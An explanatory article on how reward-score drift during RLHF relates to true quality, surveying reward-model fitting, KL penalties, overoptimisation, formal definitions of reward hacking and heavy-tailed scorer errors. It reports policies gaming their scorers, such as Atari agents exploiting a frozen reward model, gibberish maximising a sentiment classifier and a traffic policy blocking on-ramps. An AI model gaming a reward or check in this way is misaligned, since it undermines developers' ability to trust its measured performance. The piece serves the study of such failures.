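# Telling beneficial from harmful reward-distribution drift in reinforcement learning from reward models

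## What changes when a model is trained against a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot easily write down a rule for one, typically summaries, advice and conversation. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. They then collect human judgements about pairs of answers, train a second model on those judgements to give any answer a single score, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer sequence of "post-training" steps that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

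The language model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The reference model is a fixed copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The reward model scores each answer. This score is called the proxy reward because it only estimates the answer's true quality, meaning how well the answer gives the people who set the task what they want.

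### Fitting a scorer to comparisons

Developers usually ask people to compare responses rather than grade them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to text, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained ratings. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, describe a typical comparison from a public dataset, in which two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

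The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer −0.3. From the difference of 1.5, the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In this case the annotator chose the Ramaphosa answer, so the loss is 0.20. If the annotator had chosen the Zuma answer, the loss would have been 1.70, and the update would have pushed the two scores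 towards each other.

Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the formula's result. Because both answers in a pair reply to the same prompt, the added constant could differ from one prompt to the next. Zero therefore has no natural meaning on this scale, and developers set the zero point by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the scores so that the starting model's answers had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a new answer scores two points above an old one, the reward model predicts an 88% chance that a person would prefer the new one, but people's actual preferences may differ from that prediction.

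A reward model can mispredict people's preferences for several reasons. Human choices are noisy. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. Reward models also pick up biases. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the project's larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The comparisons also cover only the kinds of answer that existed when people made them.

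### The training loop and the KL penalty

Once the reward model is ready, training can run without people. The policy samples an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers that scored better than expected become more likely and the others less likely. The process repeats with the next batch. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy for two million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and its answer.

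Without some constraint, a policy trained against a reward model can learn to produce nonsense that scores highly. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages from books so that a sentiment classifier would rate the result as positive, and imposed no other constraint. The six samples they print, two for each of three passages, are all the same string of gibberish, ending "easily easily easily!" The policy's average score corresponded to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment.

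The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is large when the policy is much more likely than the reference model to give the answer. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026.

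Lambert also derives the exact policy that maximises the penalised reward. Each answer's probability under this policy is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, a plain one with probability 0.9 under the reference model and an unusual one with probability 0.1. The reward model scores the plain answer 0 and the unusual one 2.

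| | Probability of the unusual answer | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 1.58 |

A weaker penalty raises the average score by the same amount whether the unusual answer's score of 2 is correct or an error in the reward model. The penalty limits how far the policy follows the reward model but contains no information about whether the reward model is right. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep the policy's answers varied and within the range where the reward model was valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which they had not asked labellers to judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found in its experiments that the penalty had an effect on quality similar to stopping the run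 earlier.

### Four changes that share a name

Researchers use "drift" and "shift" for several different things, and a single training run can contain all of them.

Training against a reward model changes the policy's answers, as intended. KL divergence measures how much they have changed but not in what way. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarising policies had become "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant preamble. In the later summarisation project, the summaries grew longer.

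The distribution of scores also changes, which is called reward-distribution drift. If a developer uses the same reward model to score a thousand answers from the start of a run and a thousand from step 500, the later scores will usually have a higher average, and they may also be less spread out or include a cluster near the top. Tracking this drift takes almost no extra work, because training already produces the scores. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, plots three measures for its RLHF run: the training reward, a reward-model score on a separate set of prompts every five steps, and the average length of answers. Both score curves come from reward models, so they can show that a gain carries over to new prompts but not whether people would see any gain.

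A reward model's accuracy can change even when its parameters are fixed, because it now has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure accuracy by drawing pairs of answers from the current policy and counting how often the reward model ranks them in the same order as the gold reward. The gold reward is a stand-in for true quality, and in their language experiments it comes from a stronger reward model. In a small two-dimensional demonstration, accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. They argue that a reward model too simple to match human preferences exactly learns the approximation that works best for its training answers. Once the policy writes different answers, a different approximation would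 work best, and training on more of the original kind of data cannot produce it.

The summarisation project provides a clear example with real text. ROUGE, a fixed formula that scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one, agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, the same formula agreed with labellers only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The project's reward models did better on these summaries, at 62%. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new model's answers, and Meta collected fresh preferences with the latest model before each round of tuning.

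This loss of accuracy is not inevitable, at least over short runs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key that the reward had never used. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. Such a check needs questions with known answers, which many RLHF tasks lack.

Finally, developers may replace the reward model during training. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs 19 times during some runs, and a jump in scores after retraining may come entirely from the new reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers retrain the reward model as each new batch of human preferences arrives. Older reward models picked the preferred answer in about 55–60% of later comparisons from static chats and 50–55% from interactive ones. One trained on the December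 2024 batch reached 74% on that batch's static chats and 67% on its interactive ones. The older models' low accuracy probably has two causes, since the answers had changed between batches and the developers also saw signs that each batch held distinct preferences. People's grading can change too. When Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10, the absolute scores drifted during training as labellers adjusted to the policy's changing output.

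A training log records how the score distribution changes, but a developer needs to know whether the reward model is still accurate on the policy's current answers. Checking this requires a judgement of true quality, which the training loop does not provide. The practical question is how much a developer can infer about the reward model's accuracy from the change in scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends tracking score distributions during training because the policy gradually produces answers unlike the reward model's training data. It also recommends pairing this tracking with tests independent of the reward model.

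The training reward can rise while the evaluation score falls even if the reward model has made no error. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to failed runs, describes this happening when prompts are formatted one way during training and another way during evaluation.

### Two curves: proxy reward and true quality

Divergence between the proxy reward and true quality is easiest to see where true quality can be measured directly, as with the score in a video game. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the game score. They trained a reward model on comparisons between pairs of clips, each less than two seconds long. In most of the experiments, a program made the comparisons using the hidden score, so human misjudgement played no part. The researchers then froze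 the reward model from the best of these runs and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

In none of the nine games did the new agent do significantly better than agents whose reward model had kept learning alongside them, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Its score under the frozen reward model climbed in those three games while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reprinted the curves as an example of an agent gaming its reward model. The plots show one run per game, so they establish that the failure happens but give little evidence of how often.

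Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation of the reward model when it kept learning during the run, because new comparisons counted against the bad behaviour once it became common in the agent's play. The agent still exploited the reward model temporarily, especially when the labels contained errors. During these episodes, the reward model's score rose while the game score dropped.

The same two curves appear for text. In the summarisation project, researchers trained several policies against one reward model with different KL penalties, then asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the policies. With more optimisation, human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated, so people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

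Overoptimisation is training past the point where more proxy reward brings lower true quality. It often results from reward hacking, in which the policy gains proxy reward by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better. Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may earn high proxy reward on new prompts too, but the proxy measures something slightly different from true quality.

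### Why some drift is wanted

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score well, so if the scores never moved during a run, the policy would have learned nothing. Learning also depends on differences among the scores. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy answered each question eight times, and in 57% of these groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, which left almost no usable signal.

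A successful run can produce large gains. In the summarisation project, people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of the advantage came from summary length, and controlling for it lowered the preference rates for the human-feedback models by about five percentage points.

A single training run can also bring both benefit and damage. Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia, a family of small open language models, to summarise, and used the gold reward to compare the results with reference summaries. The 2.8-billion-parameter model won 28% of comparisons before reinforcement learning and 47% after ordinary PPO. It won 75% when the researchers periodically refitted the reward model to suit the policy's current answers, using the original labels. Ordinary PPO therefore raised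 the win rate substantially but left it well below what the same labels could support, though these are single runs.

Leike and colleagues explain why beneficial and harmful drift are hard to tell apart from the scores alone. Developers want policies to find solutions that people would not have thought of. Their example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. In a log of proxy rewards, such a discovery and the exploiting of a loophole in the scorer both appear as high scores for unfamiliar behaviour.

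## When is a shift in the reward distribution beneficial, and when harmful?

A developer who could measure true quality at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) could easily tell a discovery from a loophole, but whether the run had gone wrong could still depend on the standard of comparison. Researchers use three standards. The reference standard compares the policy's true quality with the reference model's. The previous-checkpoint standard compares it with the policy's true quality earlier in the same run. The prediction standard compares the gain in true quality with the gain in proxy reward, so it tests the reward model as much as the policy.

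### One curve, three verdicts

The table below shows an invented run in which proxy reward and true quality use the same scale and both start at zero. The last column is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in true quality.

| Step | Proxy reward | True quality | Change since previous checkpoint | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.2 |
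| 300 | 1.4 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| 600 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 2.2 |

The shift is harmful from step 200 by the prediction standard, from step 400 by the previous-checkpoint standard, and only at step 600 by the reference standard. At step 500, quality has been falling for 200 steps, but the policy is still better than the model the developer started with.

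The right standard depends on the decision. Someone choosing between the step-500 policy and the reference model should take the policy, though the step-300 checkpoint is better than both if it still exists. Someone deciding whether to keep training against this reward model already had reason for doubt at step 200, while quality was still rising.

Drift is harmful when true quality falls between two points of training, so anyone who calls drift harmful has to name the two points. In the invented run, the drift from step 300 to step 500 is harmful, even though the drift from step 0 to step 500 is beneficial.

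Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, sketch the same rise and fall but note that the fall can be sudden, as it was in the Atari experiments. Not every flawed proxy produces this shape. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, lists other patterns from research on best-of-n, the method that samples n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. True quality may improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

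The prediction standard is the hardest to apply because it needs both quantities on the same scale. Wahi defines the proxy gap as average proxy reward minus average true reward. If a reward model adds the same constant to every true reward, the gap can be large but is harmless, since the answers keep their correct order. Subtracting the gap at the start of training, as in the table's last column, removes the constant but not differences in units. One way around this is to compare win rates. If a two-point rise in score predicts that people will prefer the new answer 88% of the time, and they prefer it only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 23 percentage points.

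### What the formal definitions compare

Skalse and colleagues give a definition that compares any two policies, which makes it a generalised form of the previous-checkpoint standard. Write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the average proxy and true reward of a policy π. The two rewards are "hackable", relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

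Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The definition covers every pair of policies because nobody can predict which path training will take from one policy to another.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but half the true reward, so the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more proxy reward but less true reward than another.

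The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and doing so half the time, earns an average of 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary continuously, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result. Language models also choose their answers at random, so practically every learned reward model is hackable in this sense.

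We can therefore infer little about any particular run from the hackability of its reward model. The later paper also gives a corrected version of a second theorem, which covers finite sets of policies. Under a mild condition, such a set always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a perfect copy of the true ranking. The saved checkpoints of one run are a finite set, and a hackable reward model may happen to rank them all correctly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with the stronger idea that optimising the proxy strictly lowers true performance, but their formal definition requires only that it could.

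Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, adopt the reference standard. They wanted a definition that excludes rewards nobody would have chosen as a proxy and that names a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. They use the starting policy, which they call the base policy, for both purposes. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's own behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

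J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

In one traffic simulation, the true reward is shorter commuting time and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when cars drive as people usually do. A policy optimised for average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast but left cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested RLHF, using a larger reward model to supply the gold reward. The base policy scored 16.37. Training on a smaller reward model without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, the median of five runs, while training with the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81. By their definition, the unpenalised policy hacked the reward and the penalised one did not. They did not train a policy on the larger reward model because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too, so a gold reward is a safe measure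 of true quality only while no policy is trained on it.

Under this definition, reward hacking in the invented run begins at step 600. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs by step 400.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies something like the prediction standard to single answers. It defines hacking as occurring when the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward for at least one action in one situation. A reward model can meet this definition even if no policy ever gives the overrated answer. The paper's measure of misalignment is more useful for monitoring a training run because it averages the size of the error over what the policy does. However, it treats overrating and underrating alike, even though they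 can have opposite effects on training.

Even the reference model may be the wrong baseline for judging whether people are worse off, since a summarising policy can be worse than its reference model and still better than no summariser. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) instead uses the value people would get if nobody deployed an agent, and calls performance below that baseline detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but this is hardly a catastrophe, so the paper also grades harm by how far performance has dropped from the baseline towards the value of a world that bears no relation to human preferences.

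### Harmful drift, overoptimisation and reward hacking come apart

In the Atari and summarisation experiments, harmful drift, overoptimisation and reward hacking arrived together, but each can also occur without the other two.

Wahi reports reward hacking without a measured loss of quality. In a production system that looks for defects, an automatic procedure rewrote the prompt so that the system's explanations used vocabulary favoured by a judge model. The share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision, the share of reported defects that were real, did not change. The procedure changed a prompt rather than a model's parameters, and precision is only one aspect of quality, but the case shows that scores can rise sharply without any improvement in the task.

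Drift can be harmful even when the policy isn't exploiting the reward model. If a developer sets the learning rate far too high, the policy may start to write incoherent text, and a good reward model will score it lower. True quality has fallen, but the policy has gained no proxy reward from the reward model's errors and has not trained past any peak. This drift is easy to see because the proxy reward falls too.

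Step 500 of the invented run shows overoptimisation without harmful drift or reward hacking. Quality has passed its peak, but the drift since the start is still beneficial, and Laidlaw and colleagues would not count the policy as hacking because it still beats the base policy. The example depends on their definition, because in the everyday sense of exploiting a scorer's errors, the policy has probably been hacking since quality began to fall.

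Laidlaw and colleagues also consider a developer who trains on the true reward with its sign reversed. Quality would fall from the first step while the "proxy" rose. They argue that this is not reward hacking, because the reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy. For someone monitoring the run, the remedy matters more than whether the case counts as reward hacking. The developer has to replace a reversed reward, but can keep a reward that was useful at first and stop training earlier.

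### How an error in the scorer can help

Under all these definitions, a gap between proxy and true reward is neutral at best. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that some errors make the true reward rise faster. They sort errors by their effect on that rise, which adds another comparison between training on the proxy and training on the true reward.

Their mathematical setting has one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers. Each answer y has a feature vector φ(y), a list of numbers describing it. The policy has a parameter vector θ, and the answer's "logit" is the inner product of the two, ⟨φ(y), θ⟩. A softmax function turns logits into probabilities by making each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Training follows the exact gradient of the average proxy reward in infinitely small steps. Each logit then changes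 at the rate

d/dt logit(y) = π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

where the sum runs over all the other answers z. A(y) is the answer's advantage, its proxy reward minus the policy's current average. The sum carries the influence of similar and dissimilar answers. When the feature vectors are all of length one and at right angles to one another, it vanishes and the rate is simply π(y) · A(y). An answer therefore gains ground quickly only if it scores above average and the policy already gives it often.

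Suppose there are three answers with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, so its average true reward is 0.16. The table shows how fast each logit initially changes if the scorer is perfect, and if it wrongly gives the second answer a score of 0.

| Answer | True reward | Starting probability | Rate, perfect scorer | Rate, mediocre answer scored 0 |
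| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 0 | 0.69 | −0.1104 | −0.0069 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.30 | +0.1020 | −0.0030 |
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | +0.0084 | +0.0099 |

With the perfect scorer, the mediocre answer's logit grows about 12 times as fast as the best one's. In a numerical solution of the equations, the policy gives the mediocre answer 98% of the time after about 70 units of training time, and the best answer's probability has dropped from 1% to about 0.4%. The average true reward then stays near 0.5 for hundreds of units. The best answer reaches a probability of 90% only after roughly 640 units.

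With the wrong score, only the best answer's logit grows, and that answer's probability reaches 90% after about 80 units. This run would also look suspicious by the prediction standard, because proxy reward rises by 0.89 and true reward by only about 0.76. The gains differ because the wrong score assigned no reward to the mediocre answers the policy wrote at the start.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. For their theorem to apply with the rewards in this example, the best answer would have to start below about eight in a million and the bad ones between 2.5% and 5%, so the example illustrates the mechanism but not the theorem. Their simulations also fall outside the theorem's conditions. They gave the best answer a starting probability of 5%, 10% or 15% and the mediocre one 50%, with true rewards of 1 and 0.8,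 and −1 for everything else. In each case the policy stalled on the mediocre answer, for longer when the best answer was rarer. When the scorer gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy went straight to the best one. The pattern held when they estimated gradients from sampled answers, as real training does.

Whether the error helps also depends on how similar the answers are. If the feature vectors of the mediocre and best answers point in opposing directions, learning one makes the other less likely, and the policy may never reach the best answer. If the vectors are very similar, the policy may need reward for the mediocre answer to reach the best one, in which case withholding that reward is harmful.

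### Benign and harmful errors

The same equation explains why many scoring errors have little effect. An answer that scores below the policy's starting average generally loses probability, so it makes little difference how far the scorer has underrated it. The exception is an excellent answer that the scorer has pushed below the average, because the policy then fails to learn it.

Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives are also benign, because each answer's influence is proportional to its probability. Shang and colleagues bound how far such errors can move the policy within a given training time, but the bound only covers answers whose starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially as that time grows. An error that is harmless in a short run can therefore determine the outcome of a longer one. In the three-answer example, one answer's probability rose from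 1% to 90%, and the policy would have changed in the same way if the score of 1 had been a mistake.

In the familiar harmful error, a bad answer scores higher than the best one, and maximising the proxy can lead the policy to it. Shang and colleagues add a less obvious kind, in which a bad answer receives a middling score. The best answer still scores higher, so a policy that reached the proxy's maximum would be fine. But the policy can stall on the bad answer if that answer starts out more common than the best one and scores above the policy's average.

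The three-answer example shows this too if the scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 are the proxy and the middle answer is truly worth 0. The policy follows the same path as under the perfect scorer. In the first 70 units, average proxy reward climbs from 0.16 to 0.49, while average true reward rises briefly from 0.01, then falls to about 0.004. A developer who stopped there would have a policy with lower true reward than the reference model, but if training continued to 640 units, true reward would reach about 0.9.

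A "harmful" error in this sense need not cause harmful drift. It may only slow an improvement that continues throughout the run.

### Tests on language models

Shang and colleagues used the theory to build a better test of reward models. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair as a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy does not count the pair as a mistake if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average for that prompt, because such an answer should not gain probability.

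They trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, on just under 10,000 prompts. A separate reward model provided the gold reward. They then tested how well each kind of accuracy, measured before training, predicted the gain in gold reward. The Spearman correlations below, calculated from their published results, compare the ranking of the 13 reward models by accuracy with their ranking by gain in gold reward. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

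| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | 0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy did clearly better for the two Llama models and made almost no difference for the others. With only 13 reward models per policy, even a correlation of 0.40 could easily arise by chance. For Qwen, the two measures are nearly identical for every reward model, probably because Qwen had no instruction training and its own answers scored so low that harm-aware accuracy still counted almost every mistake. Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to answers that the policy rarely writes, as the theory suggests, and found no consistent benefit. Both kinds of accuracy predicted much worse when the comparisons came from a public benchmark, RewardBench2,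 instead of the training prompts.

In a second experiment, Shang and colleagues tested the beneficial error more directly by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the answer with a verb and starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed. The other gave one point for following both and zero otherwise. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the half-point reward could leave the policy following only the easy one, whereas the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. However, in about half of the runs with that pair of instructions, the policy trained on the all-or-nothing reward learned neither. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work.

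Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves out neural networks, sampling noise and the influence of one prompt on another. It also covers only rewards for complete answers, not for multi-turn conversations. They suspect that no measure built on rankings can go much further, since a ranking doesn't measure how much better one answer is than another.

### The same errors under different policies

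If a frozen reward model scores an answer wrongly, it gives that answer the same wrong score throughout training. Drift changes how often the policy writes the answer and the average reward its score is compared with. In the three-answer example, training raises the probability of an answer that scores 0.5 only while the policy's average reward is below 0.5, and lowers it once the average is higher.

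Whether training against a reward model helps or harms can depend on the policy. In the experiments, internlm2-1_8b-reward ranked 82.8% of the comparison pairs correctly, sixth among the 13 reward models. Training against it raised gold reward by 0.28 for OLMo, the largest gain any reward model produced for that policy, and by 0.22 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest gain for that policy. But gold reward fell by 1.95 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and by 0.97 for Qwen. None of the other 12 reward models lowered gold reward for any of the four policies. When a GPT model compared answers from before and after training, it preferred the trained version of the smaller Llama model less than 1% of the time and the trained version of OLMo 63% of the time.

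Harm-aware accuracy, which takes the starting policy into account, did not predict the harm either. This reward model scored 85.0% on it with the smaller Llama model, which training harmed most, and 85.4% with OLMo, which improved most.

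## Can reward scores alone show which kind of shift it is?

A rising average reward score is not enough to tell harmful drift from beneficial drift. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes two runs that used the same dialogue prompts and algorithm on different language models. A GPT-5 model judged how often each policy's answers beat those of its reference model. For Llama-3.1-8B, average proxy reward climbed between steps 1,700 and 4,200 while the win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. For Qwen3-4B-Base, both climbed, and the win rate finished at about 84%. In a legal-reasoning run from *Better Call Reward* (2026), a proxy that rewarded surface features rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while true reward stayed near zero. The average score rose in all three runs, but the drift was harmful in the first, beneficial in the second and benign in the third.

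Other features of the score distribution may be more informative than its average, but any statistic of the scores is limited in what it can show.

### Two runs with the same histogram

Suppose the proxy reward is an answer's quality plus its style, where "style" means anything the reward model scores highly but people don't care about. Two runs start from the same policy and steadily change every answer by the amounts below.

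| | Quality | Style | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run A | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Run B | −1 | +2 | +1 |

If a beneficial run A and a harmful run B have identical score histograms at every step, a rule that uses only scores gets the same input from both and must flag them equally often. If it flags 90% of runs like B, it also flags 90% of runs like A. Its recall equals its false alarm rate, so an alarm doesn't change the odds that a run is harmful. Collecting more scores or using a more sophisticated statistic doesn't help.

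To tell the two runs apart, the developer has to know something that is not in the scores. For example, if the developer knows that style can add no more than 0.5 to an answer's score, a rise of 1 must include at least 0.5 of real improvement, which rules out run B. If instead the reference model's answers are already so good that quality could add only 0.2, at least 0.8 of the rise must come from style, although quality may have held steady rather than fallen. Past runs could also help if exploits of this reward model have always produced a recognizable pattern in the histogram, such as a cluster of nearly identical high scores. A developer might also assume that the scorer's error follows a known pattern, as most of the theory does.

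Real runs will rarely match as exactly as A and B, so a score-based rule may still work in practice. The argument proves that the rule's success would depend on regularities in how policies exploit reward models, which researchers can find only by measuring quality as well as scores.

### If the error were random noise

The most convenient assumption is that a score equals quality plus random noise that has nothing to do with the answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* works out what would follow. Write r = q + z, where quality q is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and the noise z is Gaussian, independent of q, with mean 0 and variance τ². Let λ be the share of the scores' variance that comes from quality:

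λ = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Now split quality into a part that follows the score and a remainder e:

q = μ + λ(r − μ) + e

The covariance between e and r is σ² − λ(σ² + τ²), which is zero. Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so e has the same average, zero, at every score. What remains is the regression formula:

E[q | r] = μ + λ(r − μ)

Because λ is between 0 and 1, expected quality rises with the score, but by less than the score does. If noise and quality have equal variance, λ is one half, so an answer that scores two points above average has an expected quality one point above average.

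The formula also holds during training if the policy changes how often it gives each answer based only on the answer's score. Best-of-n does this, and so does the policy that exactly maximises the penalised reward, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). In both, the mix of good and bad answers at any given score stays the same, so average quality rises by λ for each point that average proxy reward rises. A developer who knew λ could then calculate the improvement from the training log, and harmful drift could never accompany a rising score.

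In the paper's experiments, however, gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. A straight-line relationship with a positive slope rules out such a fall, so at least one assumption must be wrong for those runs. The paper attributes the fall mostly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers won may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The two rewards can also disagree sharply on single answers. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the reply "A sponge" had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Out of 100 samples, the one with the highest proxy reward was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34.

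### Rare, very large errors

Noise that is independent of quality can also break the link if it is occasionally huge. In the table below, quality and ordinary noise both have a variance of 1. The only change in the last column is that the noise has a variance of 100 for one answer in 100.

| Score above average | Expected quality, ordinary noise | Expected quality, 1% large noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
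| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.1 |

About nine in ten answers that score 6 come from the 1% group, because ordinary noise rarely lifts an answer that high. These answers' scores are mostly noise, so their quality is close to average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study this effect in general in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

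*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the idea to RLHF. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The paper proves that with such an error, a policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference model stays close to zero.

Their construction makes very large errors slightly more common. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1, the reference model produces an error above 100 once in a million answers. A policy that does so once in 100 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by about 1.5 with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference model. If it instead produces errors above 10,000 once in 10,000 answers, it gets the same gain with a divergence of 0.002 nats. With Gaussian errors of the same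 variance, a gain of 1.5 requires a divergence of at least 1.5 nats.

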